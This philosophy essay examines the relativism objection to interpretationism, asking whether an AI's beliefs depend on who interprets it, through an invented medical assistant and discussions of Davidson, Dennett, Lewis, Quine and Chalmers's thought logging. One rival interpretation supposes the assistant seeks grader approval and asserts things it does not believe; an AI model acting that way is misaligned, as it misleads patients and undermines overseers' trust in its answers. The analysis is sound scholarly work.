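# The relativism objection to interpretationism when interpreters of an AI disagree

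## Interpretationism: belief as what the best interpretation attributes

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person, animal or machine has a belief or desire exactly when the best interpretation of it attributes that belief or desire to it. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to a system to make sense of what the system does. The theory goes back to work by Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis in the 1970s. Philosophers now also use it to ask whether large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, believe anything. The relativism objection is that two competent interpreters may arrive at different best interpretations of the same system, in which case what the system believes seems to depend on who is interpreting it.

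### Beliefs, desires and language models

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the last train leaves at eleven, and people can believe it, hope for it or dread it. Attitudes explain action together. Someone runs to the station because she wants to get home and believes that the last train leaves at eleven, and her running makes little sense if she lacks either the desire or the belief.

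A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large set of numerically weighted connections, that computes the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes by adding a probable word to the text and repeating the process. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making a chatbot. In pretraining, engineers adjust the weights until the network predicts well across trillions of words of text and code. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using examples of good conversation and people's rankings of answers, so that the model tends to give the kind of answer people rank highly.

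Suppose a company builds a medical assistant, a language model that answers patients' questions. During training, paid graders scored its answers. When a patient asks about ibuprofen, the assistant warns that the drug can harm the kidneys. On one interpretation, T, the assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and wants to inform the patient. On a rival interpretation, G, it believes that graders accept the sentence about ibuprofen and wants to give answers that graders accept, but it has no beliefs about kidneys. Both interpretations make sense of the warning, so an interpretationist needs to explain which is better.

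### Three accounts of the best interpretation

Davidson began with the understanding of speech. His radical interpreter arrives among people whose language she does not know and whose beliefs she cannot learn independently. She notices that a speaker holds the sentence "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (Davidson 1974) argues that a speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, so the interpreter has to work out both at once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she does this by making as much sense as she can of the speaker's behaviour as that of a rational agent with beliefs and desires more or less like her own. A Davidsonian would therefore ask whether T or G makes better sense of the assistant's talk as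 a whole.

Dennett judges interpretations by how well they predict. His standard case is a chess computer. In principle one could predict its moves from its physics or its program, but in practice both are hopelessly complicated, and it works far better to treat the machine as an opponent who wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne quotes Dennett's 1979 formula, on which really believing something is just having it occur as a belief in "the best (most predictive) interpretation". T and G predict the same answers wherever the graders had the medicine right, but where the graders shared a mistake, T predicts the correct answer and G predicts the mistaken one.

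Lewis (1974) imagined a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact: the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, what causes what in him and what would have happened had things been otherwise. The task is to get from there to his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. The best interpretation is the one that does best by six constraints, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as follows:

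- Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he is willing to assert only what he takes to be very probably true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow in a simple and uniform way from a finite stock of rules.
- Manifestation: his attitudes normally show in his behaviour, his use of language above all.
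- The triangle principle: what he means and believes stays the same whichever language the interpreter uses to report it.

For Lewis these constraints are constitutive. They are part of what it is to have beliefs and meanings, not just a guide to discovering them. (He later added a preference for contents that concern natural properties.) Truthfulness seems to favour T, because on G the assistant keeps asserting things about kidneys that it does not believe. A defender of G could reply that when the assistant says the sentence about ibuprofen, it means only that graders accept the sentence, but this reply would have to overcome generativity, which counts against odd or roundabout meanings.

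The three accounts of what makes an interpretation best can disagree. One interpretation could predict a system's behaviour slightly better than its rival but make the system seem slightly less reasonable. The relativism objection arises even when interpreters share the same account.

### Charity

All interpretation of this kind relies on some principle of charity, which says that, other things equal, the interpreter should make the subject come out rational and mostly right. Neil Wilson named the principle in 1959. W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher, applied it to translation, arguing that when a translation makes speakers say one silly thing after another, the translation is more probably at fault than the speakers. Quine wanted the translator to maximise the number of true sentences that the speakers accept. Davidson wanted the interpreter to make the subject intelligible, which sometimes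 means attributing a false belief. Suppose a patient mistypes his potassium reading of 4.5 as 2.5, and the medical assistant urges him to go to hospital at once. The advice makes sense if the assistant falsely believes that his potassium is dangerously low.

An interpreter has to apply charity from her own point of view, because she can compare the subject's beliefs with the truth only by using what she herself takes to be true. When Davidson's interpreter writes down that "Es regnet" is true just when it is raining, she relies on her own view of the weather. The same holds for Lewis's constraint, at least as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it. On that version, the interpreter generally holds that Karl ought to believe and desire what she does, with allowances for his evidence, circumstances and values. So a pharmacologist and a layman can both apply charity correctly to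 the medical assistant and still start from different ideas of what being right about a drug would be. If the assistant repeats outdated dosing advice, the pharmacologist has an error to explain, while the layman takes the advice to be correct.

### What the interpreter is for

How much this matters depends on the interpreter's role in the theory. Byrne reads Davidson and Dennett as making her judgement indispensable, and he tests this by asking whether she could be removed from the theory without loss. Suppose a theory holds that believing snow to be white just is being disposed to produce the string "snow is white". It could be presented using an interpreter who knows the subject's dispositions and looks up the matching beliefs, but removing her would lose nothing. Byrne thinks she can't be removed from Davidson's and Dennett's theories in this way. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed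 interpreter could know of a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn about them.

This reading is better supported for Davidson than for Dennett. Dennett's formula mentions an interpretation but no interpreter, and Byrne's case for reading him this way rests largely on the lack of any sign that he wanted to do without an interpreter. Byrne also notes a difficulty for Davidson, who in a 1994 reply denied ever having argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation.

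Lewis, by contrast, asked of Karl's mental states, "how do the facts determine these facts?", and said plainly that he was not asking how anyone could find out about them. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, the problem becomes almost algebraic, with the physical facts about Karl as the known quantities and his beliefs, desires and meanings as the unknowns. As with an equation, the solutions exist whether or not anybody works them out. Lewis uses the interpreter to dramatise his question, and could have given the same account without her.

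If the interpreter's judgement is part of what makes it true that the assistant believes something, interpretationists have to say whose judgement counts. If the interpreter is only a device for presenting the theory, then when two interpreters disagree, either one of them is mistaken or more than one interpretation is correct. On Lewis's picture, applying charity by their own standards would be a limitation of actual interpreters, not part of what belief is. The usual wording of his charity constraint fits a little awkwardly with this, because it refers to what the interpreter herself believes.

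Philosophers use the names for these views inconsistently. Byrne uses "interpretivism" for a narrow thesis, which he rejects. It says we can know a priori, without any particular experience, that a subject has exactly the beliefs a suitably informed ideal interpreter would attribute to him. William Child uses "interpretationism" for a looser family of similar views. Byrne reports that Dennett used "interpretationism" for a position Dennett did not hold and took to involve a sort of relativism. On that position, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether that person has style or talent. The broad sense is the most useful, and it makes interpretationism any view on which the best interpretation settles what a system believes. This includes Lewis's view, and Byrne's interpretivism is one strict version.

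### Interpretationism about language models

Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of views on whether language models have propositional attitudes. At one end are those who think attributing beliefs to a model is a category mistake. Fictionalists accept such attributions as a useful pretence, and realists, at the other end, take them literally. Interpretationism leads naturally towards realism because it bases belief attributions on patterns in behaviour and does not require any particular state inside the system to be the belief.

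Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the theory to a puzzle about names. They start from what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is right, a model's words can only inherit their meaning from words that people wrote, as a photocopy's do. Lederman and Mahowald argue that most new text can inherit meaning in this way, but new names are harder to explain. They had GPT-4 choose a historical figure, invent a name for him and recount his life. The model wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre. But the task required a name that nobody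 had used for him before, so there was no earlier reference to inherit.

On the standard theory, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to something. One could look for that intention in the people who gave feedback during training, the model's makers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find a difficulty with each, though they consider the appeal to readers the most promising and do not claim to have refuted it. They point out, for instance, that a random process might by luck produce the same prompt as a user, and the story would still seem to be about Robespierre although no user had intended anything. The puzzle disappears if the model itself has intentions.

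Interpretationism offers an account of how an AI might have beliefs, desires and intentions. In one formulation, a system has them if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must yield predictions that are accurate enough, cover a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances and are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test, since nothing tells us in advance when the apple will have that desire. People can also be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who talked for an hour with ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, might credit it with beliefs, but a table of stock replies would explain its behaviour better, including its mistakes. Attributing beliefs works better with a modern model. If told that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may say that Lu does research,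 holds office hours and reads French. Anyone who supposes that the model believes what it has just read can predict these answers in a moment, but nobody can predict them from its weights.

They conclude only that novel reference is some evidence that language models have attitudes as interpretationists understand them. They do not claim that the models are conscious, sentient or intelligent, and they have some sympathy for the reply that the new names mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use a similar link between meaning and intention to argue in the opposite direction. On their view, the models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions, so what the models write has no literal meaning. The evidence is therefore only as strong as one's confidence that "Marion Starlight" names somebody. An interpretation can also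 explain behaviour well without being the best explanation of it. T and G might both explain the medical assistant's behaviour well enough to show that it has beliefs of some kind, but leave open which beliefs those are.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more guarded and leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that the models have internal representations of the world, but that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. On interpretationism, as they state it, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals, so beliefs and desires are attributed together. Coding agents seem to fit this description, since they break a task into steps, write a plan and revise it when a test fails. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and they begin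 each session without memory of the last. The objection Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is that a model's behaviour is unstable. A small change in the wording of a question can change the behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see a single goal behind it. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers show only that it does not always say what it believes. This second suggestion is closely related to G.

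In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside whether the models have real beliefs and introduces a new term, "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if an appropriate scheme of interpretation can interpret its behaviour as believing it, and quasi-desires work in the same way. An interpretationist could offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers is only stipulating what his new term means, and this doesn't commit him to a view on whether language models have genuine beliefs. He does claim that they have quasi-beliefs, and that a core of consistency in their behaviour is enough for this even if they are erratic elsewhere. The term is useful for predicting a model without first settling what belief is. But it doesn't help us choose between T and G, because if two schemes of interpretation are both appropriate, the medical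 assistant's quasi-beliefs are as much in dispute as its beliefs were.

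## The relativism objection, premise by premise

### The medical assistant's record

The medical assistant is a made-up example, with figures chosen so that T and G predict equally well. The assistant answers 1,000 questions. The graders who scored it in training used a textbook that is right on 900 of these questions and wrong on the other 100. The assistant answers all 900 correctly. On the other 100, it gives the true answer 50 times and the textbook's answer 50 times.

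According to T, the assistant believes its medical answers. An interpreter who accepts T expects true answers, predicts 950 of the 1,000 answers correctly, and has to attribute the other 50 to false beliefs. According to G, the assistant has beliefs only about what graders accept. An interpreter who accepts G expects the textbook's answers, also predicts 950 correctly, and has to treat the other 50 as lapses, in which the assistant misjudges what graders accept or fails to act on what it believes.

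| Questions | Number | Assistant's answer | On T | On G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook right | 900 | True, and the textbook's | True belief about medicine | True belief about graders |
| Textbook wrong | 50 | True | True belief about medicine | Lapse |
| Textbook wrong | 50 | The textbook's | False belief about medicine | True belief about graders |

T correctly predicts 950 of the 1,000 answers. It would fit all 1,000 if we said that the assistant believes whatever it answers, but this wouldn't count, because an interpretation has to yield predictions in advance. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) illustrates this with a lectern. An interpreter could attribute to the lectern a belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and a desire to stay there, and then correctly predict that it will not move. But the interpreter already knew that, and chose the belief and the desire to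 fit.

Now suppose two people interpret the assistant, and neither reasons badly. A doctor knows the medicine but has never seen the training records. She marks the answers, finds 950 correct and settles on T. An auditor has the textbook and the graders' scores but knows little medicine. He finds that 950 answers match the textbook and settles on G.

### The argument

The relativism objection generalises from cases like this one:

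1. A model believes that p just in case the best interpretation of it attributes that belief to it.
2. Which interpretation is best for an interpreter depends on what she knows and on how she weighs the criteria for a good interpretation.
3. Two interpreters can differ in what they know and how they weigh the criteria without either making an error.
4. The interpretation that is best for one can then be incompatible with the interpretation that is best for the other.
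5. No neutral fact makes one of these interpretations the right one.

So what a model believes is relative to an interpreter. For the doctor, but not for the auditor, the assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, and there is no further question about which interpreter is right.

This conclusion differs from the point that a language model's answers can change with the wording of a question. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that in such cases the model may lack a definite belief and have only something like beliefs relative to a context. Those would vary with the prompt but be the same for every interpreter.

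The argument relies on a shift in the meaning of "best". Premise 1 refers to the best interpretation, as if there were only one, while premise 2 refers to the interpretation that is best for somebody. Premise 5 has to connect these two senses by denying that one interpretation is best regardless of who is asking. Even if all the premises are true, someone could still conclude that what the assistant believes is indeterminate for both the doctor and the auditor.

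### What supports the premises, and how to resist them

Premise 1 is interpretationism. The relativism objection needs only the weaker thesis that belief and best interpretation always go together, not the stronger claim that having a belief consists in being interpretable in a certain way. If the weaker thesis is true and the best interpretation varies with the interpreter, then belief varies too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) also relies only on the weaker thesis when it argues that all viable interpretationist theories imply that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires.

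One way to reject premise 1 is to identify beliefs with internal states of the believer. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, reports that most philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists do this. They pick out a belief by its role in the believer's cognitive system. Because that role is the same whoever interprets the believer, this view avoids the objection, but it requires giving up interpretationism.

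The way interpreters attribute beliefs supports premise 2. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. To apply the rule, an interpreter needs a view about what is true and what the system's interests are. The doctor and the auditor disagree on both. An animal's interests are usually easy to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses in most situations. It is much less certain which drives to attribute to language models, if any, so an interpreter of the medical assistant has to decide more for herself than an interpreter of a dog.

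Davidson accepted that an interpreter has to decide such things from her own point of view. A realist can accept this too and still deny that the best interpretation varies. The doctor and the auditor each have an opinion about which interpretation is best, but premise 1 is about the best interpretation itself. One could also fix a single interpreter for everybody and stipulate what that interpreter knows. Byrne observes that tying the truth to somebody's judgement is not in itself relativist. For example, if moral goodness is whatever an ideally impartial observer would judge good, then a person from another society who disagrees with that observer is mistaken.

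In support of premise 3, the objector can point out that the usual criteria come without weights. Lewis's list of six constraints, for example, doesn't settle how much charity to give up for a gain in simplicity. Curry also cites evidence that people do interpret differently. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding argues that intelligent, rational and well-meaning people often disagree deeply about what someone believes, even when they have the same evidence. People also use more detailed models for the beliefs of members of their own group than for those of outsiders. This shows that interpreters differ, but not that they differ without error, since stereotyping outsiders may well be a mistake. On Curry's reading, Davidson would attribute any such disagreement to missing evidence or to a failure of rationality in at least one party. Someone who agrees with Davidson will expect ideally informed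 and rational interpreters to converge.

T and G seem clearly incompatible in the way premise 4 requires. The assistant has beliefs about kidneys, doses and infections according to T but not according to G. One reply compares interpretations to scales of measurement, so that T and G would differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. This comparison is easier to accept when two interpretations word a belief slightly differently than when one leaves out a whole subject. Chalmers raises the same issue when he asks whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He calls the question tricky, though he thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language.

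Premise 5 is the hardest to establish. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of the same person may be about equally good and better than any others we can devise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the related point that many propositions could describe a single belief, and that it is not obvious that there is any deeper truth about exactly which of them the believer holds. This is good support for indeterminacy between close variants, such as believing that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and believing that it can damage them, but weaker support for a tie between T and G, which differ on what the assistant's beliefs are about.

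The 950 correct predictions on each side don't establish premise 5 either. Another thousand questions might favour T, or the assistant might change its answers as soon as it learned the graders had changed theirs, which would favour G. The objector has to assume the tie would hold in every such test. Realists look for a neutral fact in several places, including patterns in the assistant's behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them, and the naturalness of the properties its beliefs would be about.

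### Where the disagreement comes from

Whether a disagreement between the doctor and the auditor supports the objection depends on its source. In the example, they have different evidence. If they exchanged files, both would see that the textbook is wrong on 100 questions, that the assistant sides with it on half of them, and that T and G therefore do equally well. Until then, neither knows that a rival interpretation has the same score, so their disagreement shows only that neither one's evidence settles the matter, which is underdetermination. Two detectives with different files may suspect different people, but that does not make guilt relative to detectives. So a difference in evidence does not by itself support premise 5, and without premise 5 the relativist conclusion does not follow.

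The auditor and the doctor could also share all the records and disagree about medicine. Suppose the auditor believes the textbook is right on all 1,000 questions. He then thinks T and G make exactly the same predictions, and he chooses T because it makes the assistant sincere. The doctor knows that the textbook is wrong on 100 questions. She notices that all of the assistant's false answers match the textbook's, and she chooses G. They have swapped interpretations because they disagree about drugs. But the auditor is wrong about the drugs, even if nobody could blame him for trusting a textbook. If charity means making the assistant right by the facts, his interpretation rests on a mistake, and premise 3 does not apply. The disagreement supports relativism only if charity means making the assistant right by the interpreter's own beliefs.

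Suppose next that they share the records and agree about medicine, but weigh the criteria differently. T does better on charity, because it makes the assistant a sincere speaker who is mostly right. G is simpler in one respect, since it attributes beliefs about only one subject, what graders accept. Give T 8 points for charity and 6 for simplicity, and G 6 for charity and 8 for simplicity. If the doctor counts charity as 60 per cent of the total and simplicity as 40 per cent, her totals are:

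- T: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2
- G: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

If the auditor reverses the weights, G gets 7.2 and T gets 6.8. The scores are made up, and nobody has a scale for charity. But the example shows that two people could agree on every fact about the assistant and on how well each interpretation meets each criterion, and still rank the interpretations in opposite orders. The objection depends on this kind of disagreement, and also on there being no single correct set of weights.

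Finally, they might have different concepts of belief. Curry describes a priest and a deacon who know the same things about a parishioner. She questions the resurrection in Bible study but professes her faith at mass every Sunday. The priest treats thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief and concludes that she believes in the resurrection. The deacon takes her doubts at face value and concludes that she does not. Similarly, the doctor might count an assistant as believing whatever it reliably asserts, while the auditor might count only what it keeps asserting when nobody rewards it for doing so.

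Curry holds that the priest and the deacon may both be right, and he accepts relativism about belief. But a difference in concepts can also count against premise 4. If the two men mean different things by "believe", they could both be right, just as one person can be right that a tomato is a fruit and another, thinking of cooking, can be right that it isn't. Chalmers holds that several notions are close to the ordinary one of belief, and that disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. On that view, the two notions could have separate names, and the assistant would have a belief of the doctor's kind but not one of the auditor's kind, whoever was asking. Curry would need to show that the priest and the deacon share a concept and apply it differently.

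The objection is therefore strongest when the interpreters have the same evidence, agree about the world and mean the same thing by "belief", but weigh the criteria differently.

### The costs of accepting the conclusion

If belief is relative to an interpreter, what a model believes can change when only the interpreter does. Curry draws this consequence himself. Suppose the deacon adopts the priest's view of faith while the parishioner's behaviour and feelings stay the same. He was right to say that she did not believe, and he is now right to say that she does. Likewise, the auditor might decide that simplicity matters less than he had thought and switch to T. For him, the assistant now believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, although nobody has changed the network's weights.

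A relativist can reply that relational facts often change like this. A man becomes shorter than his son when the son grows, even if the man himself stays the same. But this comparison is less reassuring because beliefs also explain behaviour. Suppose a patient asks why the assistant warned him about his kidneys. The explanation that it believes ibuprofen can harm them would be true for the doctor and false for the auditor, even though the same computation produced the warning.

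Explanations by belief also yield predictions. Suppose someone tells the assistant that graders now reject the warning about kidneys. On T, it should keep giving the warning, since it still believes it and still wants to inform patients, whereas on G it should stop. What the assistant does will not depend on whether the doctor or the auditor is interpreting it. One result would not decide between T and G, because either interpreter could treat it as another error or lapse, but a long run of results might. The relativist therefore faces a difficulty whether or not T and G differ over such tests. If they differ, the results could favour one of them for everybody, which would put premise 5 in doubt. If they never differ, it is hard to say what one of them explains that the other does not.

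Interpreters have beliefs too, which on the relativist view would be relative to further interpreters, so there is also a threat of regress.

### From Dennett's contrast to thought logging

The relativism worry is nearly as old as interpretationism. In *True Believers*, which Byrne dates to 1979, Dennett contrasts two pictures of belief. On one, having a certain belief is like having a certain virus, an internal matter of fact about which observers can often make good guesses. The other, relativist picture likens belief to style or talent, so a sensible answer to whether someone has a certain belief begins with "it depends on what you are interested in." Dennett thought that neither picture, put so baldly, was fair to any serious theorist, and he took something from each. He held that belief is objective but can be discerned only by taking the intentional stance. People can choose whether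 to take the stance, but they don't decide how well it works.

Dennett admitted that his earlier work had sometimes invited a relativist reading, on which an artefact might be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He called that view intolerable. Robert Nozick had raised the problem with imaginary Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do without mentioning beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing real patterns in human behaviour. But Nozick's question was whether people have beliefs at all, whereas the doctor and the auditor agree that the assistant has beliefs and disagree about which ones. Each of them might be describing a real pattern, and Dennett wrote that the presence of one pattern does not rule out another. He thought that radically different interpretations of equal merit were a negligible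 problem in practice for human beings, because they are so large and complex. Whether the same holds for language models is an open question.

The issue has since come up in AI safety. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is headed *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter about whether a system "is" an agent*. One contributor accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but argues that claims about AI risk need another foundation, such as details of how a system works inside.

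In a 2025 paper, Chalmers hopes to use such details to find out what a system believes and wants. He calls this propositional interpretability, which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The project matters for safety because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Its central challenge is thought logging. A thought logger would take facts about a system's algorithm and internal states, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example of a chess program, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

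A thought logger attached to the medical assistant would have to use either T or G. For the assistant's answer about ibuprofen, the log could record a judgement about kidneys and the goal of informing the patient, or a judgement about graders and the goal of pleasing them. Chalmers says little about this kind of problem. He notes that theories that determine what a state represents by how the system uses it, including interpretationist theories, often leave many indeterminacies. He reports that theorists therefore increasingly also consider what information the state carries, meaning what it correlates with. This may not help much here, because the truth and the textbook agree on 900 of the 1,000 questions, so a state that correlates well with one will correlate well with the other.

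*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Utrecht, objects to thought logging on the grounds, drawn from Quine and Davidson, that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. There may then be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to log, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. Propositional interpretability would risk becoming an "interpreter-relative heuristic". The abstract adds that an AI agent's trustworthiness seems to depend on its beliefs and desires, so trustworthiness would be in doubt as well. For example, a patient has more reason to trust an assistant that wants to inform him than one that wants a good grade. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find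 stricter constraints that single out one interpretation.

The argument in the abstract does not establish full relativism. If several sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, no log is uniquely correct, but it does not follow that each log is true for the person who made it. The auditor's log might be a useful heuristic for predicting the assistant even if there were no fact, for him or for the doctor, about whether the assistant has beliefs about kidneys.

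## Indeterminacy and relativity to an interpreter

Suppose the doctor and the auditor have exchanged files, agree about medicine and have run every test they can think of, and T and G still do equally well. The doctor claims that the assistant believes ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The auditor denies it. There are at least four ways to describe their dispute:

- Underdetermination: the assistant either has the belief or lacks it, but the evidence does not settle which.
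- Indeterminacy: nothing settles whether the assistant has the belief, whoever is asking.
- Relativity to a parameter: nothing simply has a belief. The assistant has this one relative to the doctor and lacks it relative to the auditor.
- Assessment-sensitivity: the doctor's claim mentions no interpreter, but it is true when judged by her standards and false when judged by the auditor's.

A tie between T and G is compatible with all four, but only relativity to a parameter and assessment-sensitivity support the relativist's view. Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate is the best-known attempt to draw a conclusion about the facts from a tie.

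### Quine's argument

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear and seeing whether the speaker agrees. But a second translator could translate it as "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". The speaker's answers fit both translations, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one.

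According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine argues that a translator cannot settle whether "gavagai" means whole rabbits or rabbit-parts by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To ask this, the translator has already assumed a translation of the words for "is the same as". If they mean "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits rabbit-parts as well as whole rabbits. Asking the medical assistant whether it really believes what it says about ibuprofen runs into the same difficulty. If it says yes, then on T it is reporting a belief, and on G it is giving another answer that graders accept.

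So far this is only underdetermination, and Noam Chomsky objected that it never becomes anything more. Evidence underdetermines theories in every science, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". He thought two translators who accepted the same complete theory of nature could still disagree about what a speaker believes, because one could attribute their own theory to him and the other a stranger theory with the same observable consequences. Since he also held that there are no facts about a subject beyond those the physical facts fix, he concluded that no fact makes one translation right.

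This argument depends on which physical facts bear on meaning. Quine counted only the speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree in observable circumstances. Byrne traces that restriction to verificationism, roughly the view that a claim has no content beyond the observations that would confirm it. Robert Kirk raised the related objection that the argument works only if matching up the sentences that report observations captures all the facts about translation and still leaves several translations standing. Anyone who grants that has already granted indeterminacy, so the comparison with scientific theories adds nothing. If T and G fit the assistant's answers equally well, then, that shows indeterminacy only if its actual and possible answers are the only facts that bear on meaning. Someone who thinks the network's workings also matter can accept everything Quine observed about rabbits and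 still expect a fact to decide between T and G.

### How Davidson and Lewis took the argument over

Davidson accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. In one, every sentence keeps its truth value. We could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, provided we also take "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true either way, and so are all the other true sentences about Rome.

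The other kind does affect truth. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take her to mean green, which makes her statement true, or blue, which makes it false. Davidson thought that no fact decides between these options, so an interpreter can choose either one if they use it consistently. The same choice arises for the 50 questions on which the assistant repeats the textbook's mistakes. Its answers are false on T, but true if a defender of G takes its words to be about graders. In both cases, the interpreter can avoid attributing a false belief by attributing an unusual meaning.

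Davidson must answer Chomsky's question of why this is indeterminacy and not just a gap in the evidence. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, traces his answer to the premise that the evidence open to a radical interpreter exhausts the facts about meaning. Two theories that fit all of that evidence equally well therefore capture all of the facts equally well. Yet Davidson held that there are facts about meaning, and compared rival interpretations to different temperature scales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he saw indeterminacy as only a problem about knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with Gross's reading, on which an interpreter with all the evidence has nothing left to find out. It may be more accurate to say that, on Davidson's view, there are facts about what the assistant believes, but they are coarser than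 either T or G suggests.

Gross also reports an objection by Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig. If T and G are equally correct, the interpreter has to treat two sentences of her own language as equivalent when she knows that they are not. The doctor knows that a claim about kidneys differs from a claim about graders. Gross's own challenge is that psycholinguistics and neuroscience may supply evidence about meaning that neither the speaker nor a radical interpreter can readily observe. The counterpart for a language model would be evidence from inside the network. If such evidence counts, interpreters who have compared only the assistant's answers have not yet shown that their interpretations are equally correct.

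Lewis accepted only mild indeterminacy. He distrusted any method supposed to settle whether "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits or to brief stages of them. But he denied that two interpretations could meet all six of his constraints perfectly and still attribute radically different beliefs to Karl. If someone found such a pair, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

T and G differ radically, so Lewis would probably respond to a lasting tie between them by looking for another constraint. This policy is reasonable while the search continues, but it makes his denial hard to test, because he can treat any counterexample as evidence of a missing constraint. His denial also concerns perfect interpretations, whereas T and G each leave 50 answers to explain away, and a tie between imperfect interpretations is more plausible.

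### What remains determinate

If T and G are tied, no single interpretation is best, so the interpretationist's formula needs amending. One amendment uses supervaluation, a method philosophers apply to vague words. On this method, a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line between bald and not bald. Similarly, a model determinately believes p if every acceptable interpretation attributes that belief to it, and determinately lacks the belief if none does. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the model believes p. An interpretation is acceptable if it meets the theory's criteria and no rival does better.

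If T and G are the only acceptable interpretations of the medical assistant, the rule gives these results:

| Claim about the assistant | On T | On G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has beliefs | True | True | Determinately true |
| It believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | True | False | Indeterminate |
| It believes that ibuprofen cannot harm the kidneys | False | False | Determinately false |
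| It believes what it tells patients, in the ordinary sense of the words | True | False | Indeterminate |

The rule also applies to the 1,000 test questions. On the 900 where the textbook is right, both interpretations attribute a true belief, so it is determinate that the answer comes from a true belief, though not what that belief is about. On each of the other 100, one interpretation attributes a true belief and the other an error or a lapse, so it is indeterminate whether the assistant has got something right.

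An "either ... or" claim can be determinately true although neither half is. For example, it is determinately true that either the assistant believes that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys or it believes that graders accept the sentence, because the first half is true on T and the second is true on G. It does not follow that the assistant believes an "either ... or" proposition about kidneys and graders, because on G it has no beliefs about kidneys and so cannot believe a proposition that is partly about them.

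This partly answers Lepore and Ludwig. The doctor doesn't have to treat the claim about kidneys and the claim about graders as equivalent. She only has to admit that neither is determinately the content of the assistant's belief. She can still say that the assistant warned the patient because of some belief and some desire, but she can't say determinately which ones.

How much remains determinate depends on which interpretations are acceptable. If they differed only slightly in how they worded the same beliefs, nearly everything would remain determinate. Adding a third interpretation may reduce the number of determinate beliefs but can never increase it. If an interpretation on which the assistant has no beliefs were also acceptable, even the first line of the table would become indeterminate.

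### Two copies of the assistant

Suppose the company runs two copies of the assistant on identical machines in matching surroundings. The doctor interprets one copy using T, and the auditor interprets the other using G. If each attribution were simply true, one copy would have a belief about kidneys that the other lacked, with no physical difference between them to explain this.

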